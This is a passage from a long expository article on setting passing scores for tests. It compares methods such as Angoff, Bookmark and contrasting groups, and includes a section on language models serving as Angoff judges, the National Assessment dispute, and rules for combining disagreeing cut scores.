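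Across the North Carolina panels, the highest failure rate was 3.3 times the lowest in reading and 4.9 times in mathematics. Both ratios are larger than 2.74, the median Jaeger later found when the method changed. The panels came from different occupations, so they probably differ more than two well-matched panels would. A fair comparison of methods therefore needs the same mix of occupations in every panel, since comparing Angoff by teachers with Bookmark by administrators would be almost worthless.

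Linn proposes a stricter check, adapted from Lee Cronbach's idea for checking whether a test covers its subject. Two panels of comparably qualified judges, with equally competent leaders, would use the same method and instructions. The difference between their passing scores would show how much the panel and its leader matter. The spread of ratings within one panel can't show this, because the judges' ratings are no longer independent after a discussion.

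Brennan and Lockwood (1980), in *A comparison of the Nedelsky and Angoff cutting score procedures*, used a technique called generalizability theory, which splits the variation in ratings by source and predicts how much a cut score would change with new judges. For a fixed set of questions, the basic formula is

variance of the cut score = σ²(judge)/J + σ²(judge × question)/(J × I)

where J is the number of judges and I the number of questions, with the score expressed as an average per question. The first term covers judges who are strict or lenient throughout, and the second covers disagreements about particular questions. Brennan and Lockwood concluded that the differences between Nedelsky and Angoff may matter more than their apparent similarities, and blamed Nedelsky's restricted set of probabilities in particular. Because the same five judges used both procedures, a difference in personnel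 can't explain the result. But they were a single group, so the study can't show how far a second group would have differed.

Clauser, Kane and Clauser (2019), in *Examining the Precision of Cut Scores Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, point out that panels may add error of their own on top of the judges'. With P separate panels of J judges each, and leaving out the smaller question term, this gives

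variance of the cut score = σ²(panel)/P + σ²(judge)/(P × J)

Adding judges to the same panel reduces only the second term, the error from differences between individual judges. Suppose the panel effect has a standard deviation of 2 points and individual judges have a standard deviation of 5. Twenty judges in one panel give a standard error of 2.3 points, compared with 1.8 in two panels of ten and 1.5 in four panels of five. Splitting the judges requires more rooms and leaders, and panels of five may be too small to represent a profession, but most testing bodies can manage two panels of ten. Using two panels also lets the organisers estimate the panel effect from data instead of guessing it.

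Pitoniak's results show a panel effect of this kind. The Item Cluster cut scores in this table come from the calculation Pitoniak found most attractive.

| Panel and session | Method | Cut score | Share of questions | Estimated pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, morning | Item Cluster | 28.2 of 46 | 61% | 49% |
| A, afternoon | Direct Consensus | 30 of 45 | 67% | 35% |
| B, morning | Direct Consensus | 34 of 46 | 74% | 27% |
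| B, afternoon | Item Cluster | 26.5 of 45 | 59% | 49% |

Direct Consensus required more correct answers than Item Cluster in both panels, by about 5 percentage points in panel A and 15 in panel B. The panels' passing scores differed by 2 points with Item Cluster and 7 with Direct Consensus. The methods do seem to differ, but two panels are too few to tell by how much.

A misunderstanding may explain much of panel B's high score. Some of its judges believed that candidates ought to get about 75 percent of the questions right, apparently because they thought this was the examination's policy. The organisers noticed late in the morning session, and the panel settled on 74 percent. In the afternoon, the organisers dealt with the same belief much earlier, and panel A settled on 67 percent. With only panel B's result, Pitoniak could not have told whether the high score came from the misunderstanding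 or from the Direct Consensus method.

Direct Consensus is not always unstable. Pitoniak cites an earlier study in which the passing scores from two Direct Consensus panels were within one point of each other, while those from two Angoff panels were three points apart.

### How to state the gap

The simplest measure of a gap is the number of score points. Organisers can compare it directly with the gap between panels, but three points is a bigger difference on a 50-question test than on a 120-question test, and a board can't tell from the number how many people the gap affects.

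To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the board can divide it by a standard error calculated from repeated panels, like the 2.8 in the invented case. The standard error of measurement is unsuitable because it concerns error in candidates' scores, not variation between panels. A standard error calculated from judges who sat in the same room is likely to be too small.

Linn uses "standard error" in another sense, to mean the standard deviation of the results that several methods give. That figure describes how uncertain a standard is if any of those methods would have been acceptable. It can't show whether two methods really differ.

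Failure rates put the gap in terms a board cares about, but they depend on who took the test. They also depend on where the cut scores fall, because a gap affects only the people who score between them:

share of candidates reclassified ≈ size of the gap × share of candidates per score point

In the earlier example of 50 questions and two equal groups, about 4 percent of candidates got each of the scores around 34, so the choice between passing scores of 31 and 34 affected 12 percent of them. Few candidates scored between 17 and 20, so a choice between those two passing scores would affect only 3 percent.

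Pass/fail tests often have cut scores in the range where many candidates score. On the accountants' examination, moving the cut score by one point near the average changed the result for about 4 percent of candidates. Pitoniak assumed 40,000 candidates and calculated that the average difference of 19 percentage points between the methods' pass rates would change the result for 7,600 of them. Two ways of calculating panel B's Item Cluster cut score gave values less than half a point apart, but the choice between them would still affect 800 candidates.

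When both cut scores apply to the same test scores, the share of candidates reclassified equals the difference between the failure rates, because everyone who fails at the lower cut score also fails at the higher one. The two figures can differ when the methods use different scores or rules, for example when one sets a single minimum total and the other a minimum for each section. Each method might fail 30 percent of candidates but not the same 30 percent, so the organisers have to count the candidates whose result changes. A full report would give the gap between the cut scores in points with its standard error, both failure rates, and this count.

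### Language models as a second panel

Repeated panels are expensive, which makes language models attractive as judges. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, published by Kassab, Shadan and colleagues in September 2026, was the first study in medical education to compare these models with human judges. Ten faculty members at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates and five models (versions of GPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and MedGemma) estimated how borderline students would do on a 120-question examination. The models received the correct answers, the training slides and the students' earlier grade averages, much as the faculty had.

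The faculty's cut score was 69.13 percent and the models' was 68.94. After an identical adjustment for measurement error, each cut score failed 21 of the 73 students. Kassab and colleagues also report perfect agreement on which students failed, but this follows from the matching failure rates, because both cut scores apply to the same test scores.

The paper's statistical test gives a 95 percent interval of about −2 to 3 points for the difference. This interval accounts for chance variation from the 120 questions but not from the choice of judges. The paper's standard errors for the choice of judges are 2.33 points for the faculty and 1.28 for the models, which combine to about 2.7. The two results could therefore match here even if the true difference were 5 points in either direction.

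The models agreed with one another much more closely than the faculty did, with individual cut scores ranging from 66 to 72 percent, compared with 59 to 81 percent for the faculty. The models' estimates also correlated somewhat more strongly with the questions' real difficulty (0.55 compared with 0.44), although Kassab and colleagues did not test whether this difference was statistically significant.

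Close agreement is a good sign only if the models make their errors independently. Suppose that k models share a common error, perhaps from similar training data, and each has an error of its own. Then

variance of their average = σ²(shared) + σ²(own)/k

The spread among the models measures only the second term. If the shared error had a standard deviation of 5 points, the true standard error of the models' cut score would be about 5.2, but the calculation would still give 1.28. Adding more models wouldn't help. Panels of people have the same weakness when they share an assumption, as the accountants did with their 75 percent, but organisers can recruit the next panel from somewhere else.

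*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found evidence of a shared error when it compared models' difficulty labels with real data from a large reading and writing test. The best model, GPT-4.1, had an agreement of 0.578, where 1 is perfect. All the models struggled to recognise hard questions, and the more advanced GPT 5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were. An Angoff panel with that tendency would expect too much of borderline candidates and set the cut score too high.

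This did not happen in the medical study, where the GPT model gave the lowest cut score of the five. Both panels had the students' grade averages, which may have held the estimates down. Kassab and colleagues warn that this shared information may also have helped to bring the panels' results together. They ran each model only once, so nobody knows how much a model's cut score would change on a second attempt. Their paper also calls the GPT model 5.2 in some places and 5.4 in others.

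Organisers can easily check some of this by running each model several times, withholding the grades in half the runs, and using questions that have never been published. They can also subtract the real success rates of borderline candidates from each model's estimates to see whether the models are wrong about the same questions. If the models' errors are more alike than those of human judges, five models should count as fewer than five judges, perhaps as little more than one.

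Comparing faculty with a panel of models that also uses Angoff compares two panels, not two methods. The medical study also included a different method, a formula based on the score of the student at the 95th percentile. The formula's adjusted cut score was 3.5 points higher than the faculty's, and it failed 26 students instead of 21.

Models have one advantage for comparing methods. In a fresh session with the memory features off, a model has no record of its earlier ratings, so it can use Angoff and then Bookmark without the first result influencing the second. Organisers could use this to rehearse a comparison and find unclear instructions before they pay for two expert panels.

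## What agreement or disagreement says about a passing score

Suppose a board runs a fair comparison and still gets passing scores of 31 and 34 on its 50-question test. Measurement specialists have argued since the 1970s about what such a gap means. Some think it discredits passing scores altogether, while others find it no more alarming than two committees making different decisions.

### Arbitrary, or only a matter of judgment

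Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, argued that every known method of setting a cut score is arbitrary or starts from arbitrary premises. Skill varies continuously from none to excellence, and Glass saw no point where incompetence ends. For example, any minimum typing speed above zero for holding a job as a secretary has exceptions, and somebody must decide how many to allow. Choosing the cut score that does the least harm still requires somebody to decide how much worse a wrong pass is than a wrong fail.

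Glass took the gap between methods as evidence of how much these arbitrary choices matter. Glass used the example of Andrew and Hecht's study, giving the passing scores as 69 percent with Ebel's method and 46 percent with Nedelsky's, slightly further apart than Washington does. Glass assumed that candidates averaged 90 on the 180 questions, with a standard deviation of 22.5, and estimated that 7 percent would pass under Ebel's method and 63 percent under Nedelsky's.

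Those pass rates depend heavily on the assumed average. If candidates for a professional examination averaged 70 percent, with the same standard deviation, about 53 percent would pass under Ebel and 97 percent under Nedelsky. The choice of method would still decide the result for more than four in ten.

Nobody who replied to Glass denied that cut scores rest on judgment. James Popham answered that a judgment need not be capricious, and Shepard describes this as the most widely adopted reply. In *Establishing Performance Standards and Setting Cut-Scores*, Rogers and Ricker (2006) list four others who argued similarly, including Ronald Hambleton. They add that testing depends on professional judgment in many other places, such as writing questions and marking essays.

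Popham's reply addresses the charge that standards are set on a whim, but it doesn't explain the gap between passing scores. Two careful panels can give good reasons for every estimate and still set passing scores 20 points apart. Shepard agreed that people can set standards carefully but didn't think this refuted Glass.

Hambleton, Popham and Michael Scriven also argued that a flawed standard is better than none. Shepard agreed only if a pass/fail decision is unavoidable, the test is a valid basis for it, and the benefits outweigh the harm to people the cut score misclassifies.

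Glass thought that setting no standard could be the safer choice, citing a Florida school district that changed its definition of intellectual disability in 1975. The old rule was an IQ below 75. The new rule required pupils to fall below all of several cut scores, and so few did that the special classes emptied and their pupils moved to ordinary classes, where teachers lacked the training and materials to teach them. After a chaotic first month, the district went back to the old rule.

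Glass proposed judging change instead, since people can usually agree that a rise in performance is good and a fall is bad. That may work for a school programme, but a licensing board can't license a surgeon just because the surgeon has improved. Boards have to set a passing score, so the most useful part of Glass's argument for them is the warning about how much that score can depend on the method.

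### Treating the spread as error

Linn drew the more limited conclusion that people who want a cut score to hold regardless of method should treat the differences between methods as error and report how large it is. Linn's main example is Kentucky, which used three methods on each of 18 school tests introduced in 2000. On the elementary reading test, 56.5 percent of pupils were proficient or better under the Bookmark method, 29.4 percent under contrasting groups, and 15.3 percent under the newer Jaeger-Mills method. The standard deviation of these three percentages is 20.9 percentage points, which Linn treats as a standard error.

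The standard errors in Linn's tables average 12.9 points over the 18 tests, although the paper's text gives the average as 10.82. Each standard error is very rough because it is based on only three methods. Linn points out that even the smallest, 4.26 points, is large compared with the yearly gains that federal law was then likely to require of schools.

That comparison overstates the problem for measuring progress. A state keeps the same cut score from year to year after adopting it. If the cut score is too lenient, it inflates the percentage of proficient pupils in both years, so much of the error cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Linn's standard error applies more directly to a statement such as "56 percent of our pupils are proficient".

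Such statements mean little to someone who doesn't know how the cut score was set. Linn cites a comparison of three commercial tests, whose publishers classed 24, 40 and 55 percent of American fourth graders as proficient or better in reading. Each publisher evidently meant something different by "proficient", which a parent might reasonably take to mean a grade of B or C. Linn concludes that the variation makes the term meaningless.

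A state could reply that it never promised a result that would hold under every method. If it defines "proficient" as the level its own Bookmark panel chose, a different result from another method doesn't show that the panel's score is wrong, because the two methods address different questions. This position is consistent, but the state would have to explain its definition whenever it used the word. Linn doesn't extend the argument to abolishing passing scores for licences, which need them. A licence also depends less on a shared meaning of "proficient", because its practical meaning is that the holder may practise.

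### A policy between two limits

Kane compares cut scores to health guidelines in a chapter of Blömeke and Gustafsson's *Standard Setting in Education* (2017). On 17 June 1998, the National Institutes of Health changed the cut scores on the body mass index, which reclassified almost 30 million Americans as overweight. A committee chose the new cut scores, guided by research linking body mass to heart disease and diabetes. The research supported their general location, but the exact values were somewhat arbitrary and did not mark the true borders of overweight and obesity.

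Kane thinks people should judge a passing score in the same way, by whether it achieves its purpose without serious side effects. A licensing examination should protect the public from incompetent practitioners, treat candidates fairly, and not unduly restrict the supply of practitioners. Evidence about protecting the public can give a lower limit for the passing score, evidence about fairness and supply can give an upper limit, and any score between the two is defensible. For example, if a job involves lifting, the heaviest object a worker must lift gives a lower limit for a strength test.

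On this view, a gap between two passing scores matters only if one of them falls outside the limits. If a board has good evidence for limits of 29 and 36, it can defend either 31 or 34. If it then learns that practitioners who scored below 33 often make dangerous mistakes, it should reject 31 because of that evidence, not because another method gave 34.

Kane admits that the limits are much harder to find for most educational tests. Nobody knows how much mathematics a school leaver needs, and the amount is different for a future engineer and a future sociologist. If the limits are very far apart, almost any two methods will give acceptable scores. People can therefore use Kane's approach to excuse nearly any gap between scores unless somebody finds the limits.

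Kane also expects methods to suit the skill. Cizek describes Kane's distinction between analytic models, in which a skill can be assessed in small parts, and holistic models, in which it is highly integrated. Angoff judgments fit the analytic model better because they are made one question at a time. Judging whole performances may be more suitable for a skill like classroom teaching, and if the result disagrees with Angoff, the reason might simply be that Angoff was the wrong choice.

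A board should justify its choice of method before it sees the scores, because almost any method can look suitable afterwards. Shepard reports that the committee for an American landscape architecture examination switched from Angoff to Nedelsky to raise the pass rate, which state boards expected to be higher. The committee may have been right about the pass rate, but it used the choice of method to make a policy decision.

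### What a gap can refute

Zieky and Jaeger both held that there is no true cut score. If they are right, a gap between methods can't show that 31 or 34 is far from the true score, though it can still disprove other claims.

Cizek quotes Jaeger as allowing that a right answer might exist "in the minds of those providing judgment". If the same judges use two methods with the same performance standard, learn nothing new in between, and set passing scores of 25 and 38, then either they changed their minds, they had no settled view, or at least one method failed to capture what they meant. If separate panels used the two methods, the judges may have meant different things.

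A large gap between well-matched panels shows that the performance standard doesn't determine the passing score. The panels turned the same description of a borderline candidate into different numbers. The board therefore can't honestly tell a candidate who scored 32 that any competent panel would have reached the same result.

The gap between 31 and 34 doesn't show which score is wrong, or even that either panel made a mistake. The choice between them affects only candidates with 31 to 33 points, so most results stay the same.

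Whether two methods agree can also depend on whether the board compares passing scores or failure rates. The passing scores in Skakun and Kling's surgery study looked fairly close, but Shepard gives the failure rates as 23 percent for Nedelsky and 46 percent, twice as high, for one of the Ebel versions.

Averages can hide disagreement too. If two groups of ten judges come from the same profession, their average cut scores will probably be close even if individual judges' scores range from 20 to 42. Shepard warns against treating such averages as evidence of consensus. Close averages show that another group of the same kind would probably set a similar score, but the judges may still have no shared idea of the borderline candidate.

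### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement between two methods is reassuring to the extent that they would probably have disagreed if something had gone wrong. A simple calculation shows how much this depends on whether both methods could have gone wrong in the same way.

Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that the first panel's passing score is off by 6 points because of a fault like that of the accountants who wrongly believed that 75 percent was the examination's policy. Each method's score also varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the gap between two scores without faults has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points. The board counts a gap of 2 points or less as agreement.

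Two sound scores will agree 52 percent of the time. If only the first score has the fault, they will agree 8 percent of the time. If both have it, they will agree 52 percent of the time again, because the fault moves both scores equally. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the first score has the fault after the board has seen the two methods agree:

chance of a fault = 0.25 × a / (0.25 × a + 0.75 × 0.52)

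Here a is the chance of agreement when the first score has the fault.

| Chance that the second method shares the fault | Chance of agreement if there is a fault | Chance of a fault after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 5% |
| 50% | 30% | 16% |
| Certain | 52% | 25% |

In the bottom row, the board learns nothing about the fault from the second method. Noise in the methods also weakens the evidence. If chance variation had a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 2, agreement between methods with no fault in common would reduce the chance of a fault only to 19 percent.

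Two exercises can most easily share a fault when they use the same judges, as the school district's two did. Using separate judges keeps one group's quirks from affecting both scores, but it doesn't remove opinions common to a profession. If lawyers benefit from keeping newcomers out, for example, two panels of lawyers may both set the passing score too high.

Discussion can strengthen such opinions. Cizek summarises a review by Anne Fitzpatrick, who found that when judges already lean towards one position, discussing it tends to push them further in that direction. Two panels that start out slightly too strict could each become stricter through discussion, even if they never meet. Having judges record their ratings privately and structuring the discussion carefully both help to limit this.

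Information about pass rates can bring panels together for a different reason. Suppose one panel starts at 27 on the invented test and another at 37. The organisers tell them that these passing scores would fail 22 and 62 percent of candidates. If both panels expect about 40 percent to fail, both will probably move to 31 or 32. Their judgments of the questions are still ten points apart, and they agree about the passing score only because they already agreed about the failure rate.

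That agreement still has some value. Shepard thought that when competence is hard to judge from the questions alone, the sensible approach is to consider the pass rate directly. If the judges know the candidates well, their expectation of 40 percent may be the best evidence available. But the board shouldn't count that expectation twice just because two panels shared it.

Agreement is most persuasive when the two methods use different people, information and kinds of judgment. For example, an Angoff panel of senior nurses might rate the questions without seeing pass rates, while ward supervisors elsewhere sort newly trained nurses into competent and not competent without seeing their test scores. The panel may misjudge how hard the questions are, and the supervisors may favour nurses they like, but neither mistake would affect the other group. If the two passing scores are close and both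 groups are reasonably large, the scores could be seriously wrong only by coincidence or because of a belief both groups share.

### One method or several

Jaeger, Hambleton, Shepard and Stephen Koffler all advised using several methods and considering the results together. Shepard compared this to triangulation in research, where investigators measure something in several ways because no single measure is good enough. For licensing and graduation tests, Shepard wanted boards to at least balance judgments of the questions against pass rates, and blamed every embarrassing standard in the literature on neglecting one or the other. Shepard preferred to check judgments of the questions with the contrasting-groups method.

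This advice doesn't assume that a true cut score exists. A second method can add information that the first lacks, such as how many apparently competent people would fail. The expert committees mentioned earlier needed this kind of information, because their passing scores would have failed more than half of a group of trained candidates.

Cizek and Michael Bunch prefer to choose one method well and carry it out well. Cizek has likened standard setting to due process in law. On this view, a cut score is sound because people properly followed a rational set of rules, much as a verdict is sound because the trial was fair. A different result from another procedure would therefore not invalidate the cut score.

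Practical arguments also support this side. Linn notes that, because of the cost, programmes seldom use several methods. The money could instead pay for a second panel using the same method, which would show how much the result depends on the judges. A board with two passing scores may also be tempted to choose the more convenient one and justify it afterwards.

But following a method's rules correctly can't reveal a fault in the rules. Even an expertly run Nedelsky panel can't record an 80 percent chance of success, and more Nedelsky panels would have the same problem. A second method is worth its cost when it can detect a mistake that the first can't and a wrong passing score would do real harm. If the two methods are similar, or the available judges don't know the candidates well enough to use the second, a second panel using the first method is probably a better use of the money.

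### The dispute over the National Assessment

The longest argument about what these comparisons prove concerns the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal survey of what American pupils know. Its Governing Board began setting three achievement levels (basic, proficient and advanced) in 1990 and used versions of the Angoff method through 1996. For each multiple-choice question, judges estimated the probability that a pupil at the border of each level would answer correctly.

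The levels were demanding from the start. According to Linn, the proficient level in mathematics in 1990 was between the 85th and 88th percentiles, depending on the grade. In *Educational Achievement Standards* (1993), the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed this first attempt to set the levels and found the approach procedurally flawed.

Shepard, Glaser and colleagues (1993), in *Setting Performance Standards For Student Achievement*, evaluated the 1992 levels on behalf of the National Academy of Education. They ran four field studies, each with more than 1,000 pupils in grades 4 and 8, and concluded that the levels were unreasonably high. Their report called the Angoff procedure "fundamentally flawed" and recommended that the Board stop using it or any other method based on judging questions.

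Part of the case against the levels came from comparing results within the Angoff method. The National Research Council's *Setting Reasonable and Useful Performance Standards* (1999) summarises the finding that the cut score for a level changed notably depending on whether it was based on easy or hard questions, and on multiple-choice or written answers. The same judges had rated all the questions with the same borderline pupil in mind, so the cut scores should have been similar. Education Week (1993) reported the evaluators' explanation that the judges "could not maintain a consistent view" of that pupil.

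This is strong evidence that the judgments on individual questions were inaccurate, but weaker evidence that the levels were too high. Angoff estimates usually lean towards the middle, which alone would make the hard questions give a higher cut score than the easy ones, even if every judge had a clear and steady picture of the borderline pupil. The errors might also largely cancel in the total, as they did in the medical examination study.

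The critics argued that the levels were too high, citing outside evidence such as the courses pupils took and their results on Advanced Placement examinations, which can earn college credit. More pupils seemed to do well by these measures than the National Assessment levels implied. But this argument assumes that the measures and the levels reflect the same standard. The National Research Council itself warned that the Assessment's "advanced" level bears no relation to success in Advanced Placement courses. If so, a difference between the two percentages doesn't show that either is wrong.

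The comparison is also harder to interpret because the Board meant its levels to express what pupils should know, at a time when politicians wanted "world class" standards. A low percentage of proficient pupils might show that the level was too high, or that schools were falling short of a demanding goal. A contrasting-groups study based on teachers' ordinary expectations can't show which explanation is right, because the Board may have wanted pupils to do better than teachers expected.

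The evaluators made another criticism that applies however ambitious the levels should be. The published descriptions listed what pupils at each level should be able to do, but the evaluators found that these lists often didn't match what pupils in the relevant score range had done on the test. Anyone can check such a claim against pupils' answers. If pupils above the cut score can't do what the description says they can, the description or the cut score has to change.

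Kane, Cizek and William Mehrens defended both the procedure and the levels. Cizek's point that researchers had hardly tested the charge about borderline pupils applies here too. In a later chapter, Kane answered the outside comparisons more generally. He wrote that other measures can be used to check a cut score, but the value of the check depends largely on how good and how suitable those measures are. This point weakens the argument from Advanced Placement results more than the argument from the descriptions.

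The 1996 science assessment made the Board's position harder to defend. The grade 8 judges said they weren't confident that they shared an idea of performance at the different levels, and they were dissatisfied with their results. When the organisers called them back, the judges lowered the cut scores. Both times, the public representatives were stricter than the educators, whereas the two groups had differed very little in earlier subjects.

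A committee of the Board then compared the science results with an international study, Advanced Placement results and the Board's levels in other subjects, and recommended changing seven of the nine cut scores. The details are unclear because the National Research Council says the committee raised four, lowered five and left two alone, which adds up to eleven rather than nine. As many as 40 of the roughly 190 questions at a grade moved from one level to another.

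The National Research Council took these changes as the Board's confirmation that its method gave unreasonable results. A policy body is entitled to change a panel's recommendation, so the changes alone don't prove that the method failed. The more serious problem is that the committee kept no record of its reasoning, so nobody outside it could judge whether the new cut scores were better. Any later agreement between the science levels and the other tests would be weak evidence for the new cut scores, because the committee had used those tests to choose them.

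The National Research Council also called the process "fundamentally flawed" and recommended replacing it. Several earlier evaluations had reached similar conclusions, but they were not all independent. Linn led a technical review in 1991 and was one of four authors named on the 1993 evaluation, and the National Research Council drew on both, along with a later paper by Linn. Glass, Shepard and Linn all worked at the University of Colorado. The defenders had connections too, since the Governing Board published Cizek's reply to the 1993 evaluation. The auditors' report and a review that the Board itself had commissioned add some independent support for the criticism, so the evaluations represent more than one independent opinion, but fewer than their number suggests.

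Despite the verdicts, the levels stayed in use. The critics had no proven replacement, and they accepted that changes in the percentage of pupils above a fixed cut score could still be informative. A committee of the National Academies reviewed the levels again in 2017 and stressed that cut scores reflect value judgments as well as technical considerations. It recommended removing the levels' official "trial" status once the Board had shown that the descriptions, questions and cut scores matched. By law, that status lasts until the Commissioner for Education Statistics finds the levels reasonable, valid and informative to the public. The reports on the 2024 assessments still described the levels as on trial, more than thirty years after the Board first set them.

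## Settling on one cut score when methods disagree

A board may accept that 31 and 34 are both defensible passing scores, but its rules still need one number. It can settle on that number in several ways, and the resulting scores can differ as much as the original ones did.

The school district had plenty of room for this. Besides answering the yes/no questions and marking their rosters, its teachers estimated what share of the district's pupils would fall into each level, and the organisers looked up the cut scores that would produce those shares. For Level 2 this gave 30 percent of the total score, compared with 34 percent from the yes/no questions and 48 percent from the rosters. Five simple rules turn these three results into five different cut scores:

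| Rule | Level 2 cut score |
|---|---|
| Take the lowest | 30% |
| Take the median | 34% |
| Average all three | 37% |
| Drop the rough estimate and average the other two | 41% |
| Take the highest | 48% |

The first rule would put no pupils in Level 1, and the last would put 12 percent there. An official who already had a number in mind could probably credibly defend whichever rule came closest to it.

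### Averages and fixed weights

The most obvious rule is a weighted average. With two methods,

final cut score = w × (first cut score) + (1 − w) × (second cut score)

where w is the first method's share of the weight. Geisinger and McCormick, whom Davis-Becker and Buckendahl quote, advise decision makers to be ready to combine diverging results, "perhaps with a predetermined weighting system". On the invented 50-question test, equal weights give 32.5, so a candidate needs 33. Giving the contrasting groups twice the weight of the Angoff panel also gives 33. When the results are this close, the exact weights hardly matter.

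They matter a great deal when the results are far apart, and Davis-Becker and Buckendahl object that nobody knows beforehand how well each method will work. In 2001, Pennsylvania's education department needed three cut scores on each of six school tests and had results from both the Bookmark and borderline group methods. According to Zwerling's *The Performance Levels and Associated Cut Scores*, which reconstructed the process from the department's spreadsheets, the department averaged the two results, added a quarter of a standard error, and then lowered three of the 18 cut scores by 30 or 40 points. Zwerling worked for a teachers' union that was in litigation with the department, but the figures come from the state.

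The failing boundary on the grade 11 reading test came out like this:

| Source | Cut score | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bookmark | 1000 | 9.8% |
| Borderline group | 1248 | 40.8% |
| Final | 1140 | 24.8% |

Twenty judges took part in the Bookmark exercise, which set the boundary for *proficient* at 1243. The borderline group consisted of two pupils, the only ones in the state whom the participating teachers had placed on that border, and it produced a higher cut score. Giving the two results equal weight, along with the small increase, added almost 17,000 pupils to the number failing.

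Zwerling also compared the levels with verbal scores on the SAT, a college admission test, in three districts. The 33 pupils below the failing boundary averaged 457, and the 67 in the level above averaged 446. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the comparison leaves out weak readers who never took the SAT. Still, if the boundary separates failing from passing readers, the pupils above it ought to have scored higher.

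Seven of the 18 "averages" fell outside the range of the two results they came from. At five boundaries, the two methods agreed so closely that adding a quarter of a standard error pushed the final cut score above both results. At two others, the special reductions took it below both.

A board could instead weight each result in proportion to 1/(standard error)². If the Angoff result has a standard error of 1 point and the contrasting-groups result has one of 2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the cut score is 31.6. In Pennsylvania, a realistic standard error for two pupils would have reduced their influence to almost nothing. But a standard error may be small only because one forceful judge persuaded the others. It also doesn't reflect faults in the method, such as Nedelsky's missing probabilities, because they affect every judge's ratings.

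### Rating each method after the fact

Davis-Becker and Buckendahl propose waiting until the methods have run and then giving more weight to the ones that worked well. They collected 15 criteria from earlier guidelines, ten on procedure, three on internal consistency and two on external evidence, and applied them to the school district and to a licensing examination. These are their ratings, with a dash where a criterion doesn't apply:

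| Criterion | District: pupil shares | District: yes/no Angoff | District: rosters | Licence: yes/no Angoff | Licence: Bookmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Qualified judges | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Representative panel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Judges understood the test, its uses and the candidates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Judges understood the performance levels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
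| 5. Proper training | No? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Suitable method | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? |
| 7. Organisers followed the method or had good reason to change it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8. Judges could revise their cut scores | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 9. Judges received data | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10. Judges understood the method and felt confident | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
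| 11. Judges agreed with one another | Except Level 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 12. Ratings of questions matched their real difficulty | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| 13. Ratings of people matched other measures | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| 14. Expectations consistent with other documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 15. Reasonable results | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Some criteria matter more than others. An unqualified panel ruins a result, while a missing questionnaire about the judges' confidence only makes the result harder to defend.

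Davis-Becker and Buckendahl call the district's first exercise a modified Hofstee method, but it used only part of Hofstee's procedure, because the teachers never said which cut scores they would accept. It does poorly on the criteria in the table, which rules out its 30 percent result. Of the two remaining methods, the yes/no questions meet every criterion that applies, while the rosters fail two. Anyone who only counted the criteria met would lean towards the yes/no result of 34 percent.

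Davis-Becker and Buckendahl recommend the middle of the range instead, which is about 41 percent. In the comments beside the ratings, they explain that the yes/no answers for Level 2 tracked the questions' difficulty less well than those for Level 3. Teachers also had a motive to keep the Level 2 boundary low, because the test results would reflect on them. The rosters had the opposite problem, since the pupils whom teachers put in Levels 1 and 4 scored too much like those in the middle levels. For Level 4 they again recommend the middle, about 86 percent, between the rosters' 77 and the yes/no figure of 95. At Level 3 the two results were 63 and 66 percent, so the choice made little difference.

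These comments are sensible, but they are never converted into weights, so another expert could read the same table and settle on 36 or 46. Taking the midpoint also keeps half of any error that the organisers could have corrected. Correcting for the rounding in yes/no answers, as estimated earlier, changed the district's 34 percent to about 42 and its 95 percent to about 80. If that correction is roughly right, the midpoint is fine for Level 2 and about six points too strict for Level 4.

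For the licensing examination, the organisers trained 40 educators and practitioners together, then split them into two panels, which used yes/no Angoff and Bookmark in opposite orders. The Angoff cut score was 59 percent of the total and the Bookmark cut score was 55 percent. This four-point difference changed the pass rate from 75 percent with Angoff to 87 percent with Bookmark.

Bookmark had two technical problems. Many questions allowed partial credit, which made the task harder to follow, and the organisers ordered the booklet by raw results instead of using item response theory. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl also suspect that some judges disagreed with the order of the questions, which tends to produce an early bookmark and a low cut score. But the deciding factor was criterion 15. The Angoff pass rate was closer to past results and to what the training programmes said about their own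 students, so the board was advised to put more emphasis on the Angoff result of 59 percent.

Criterion 15 deserves some suspicion. The training programmes' ratings are useful information about the candidates, but a board that always prefers the method closest to last year's pass rate will keep last year's standard whatever its panels think. Someone who already knows that one method's cut score gives a strange pass rate may also more easily notice that method's other faults.

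An easy way to limit this is to have somebody who hasn't seen the cut scores rate criteria 1 to 10 from the training records, the questionnaires and the judges' qualifications. The same person can rate criterion 11 from the spread of the judges' scores alone. Criterion 15 then comes last, so everyone can see whether it changed the answer.

### Kentucky's synthesis panels

Kentucky gave the problem to another group of people. After using its three methods on the 18 tests (six subjects, each at elementary, middle and high school), the state gave all the results to committees of teachers, who recommended final cut scores to the State Board of Education. Linn reports the percentage of pupils who would count as proficient or better under each method and under the committees' choice, which Kentucky called the synthesis:

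| Test | Bookmark | Contrasting groups | Jaeger-Mills | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary reading | 56.5 | 29.4 | 15.3 | 57.2 |
| Elementary mathematics | 35.2 | 19.5 | 20.7 | 31.2 |
| Elementary science | 35.4 | 24.5 | 4.7 | 35.9 |
| Elementary social studies | 48.4 | 27.2 | 4.5 | 39.8 |
| Elementary arts and humanities | 15.3 | 24.8 | 11.0 | 13.3 |
| Elementary practical living | 44.8 | 24.7 | 16.4 | 45.4 |
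| Average of all 18 tests | 34.8 | 25.8 | 12.4 | 33.3 |

In elementary reading, the average of the three methods is 33.7 percent and their standard deviation is 20.9 points. If Kentucky had adopted the average, and if the three methods were a random sample of the acceptable ones, the standard error of that average would be

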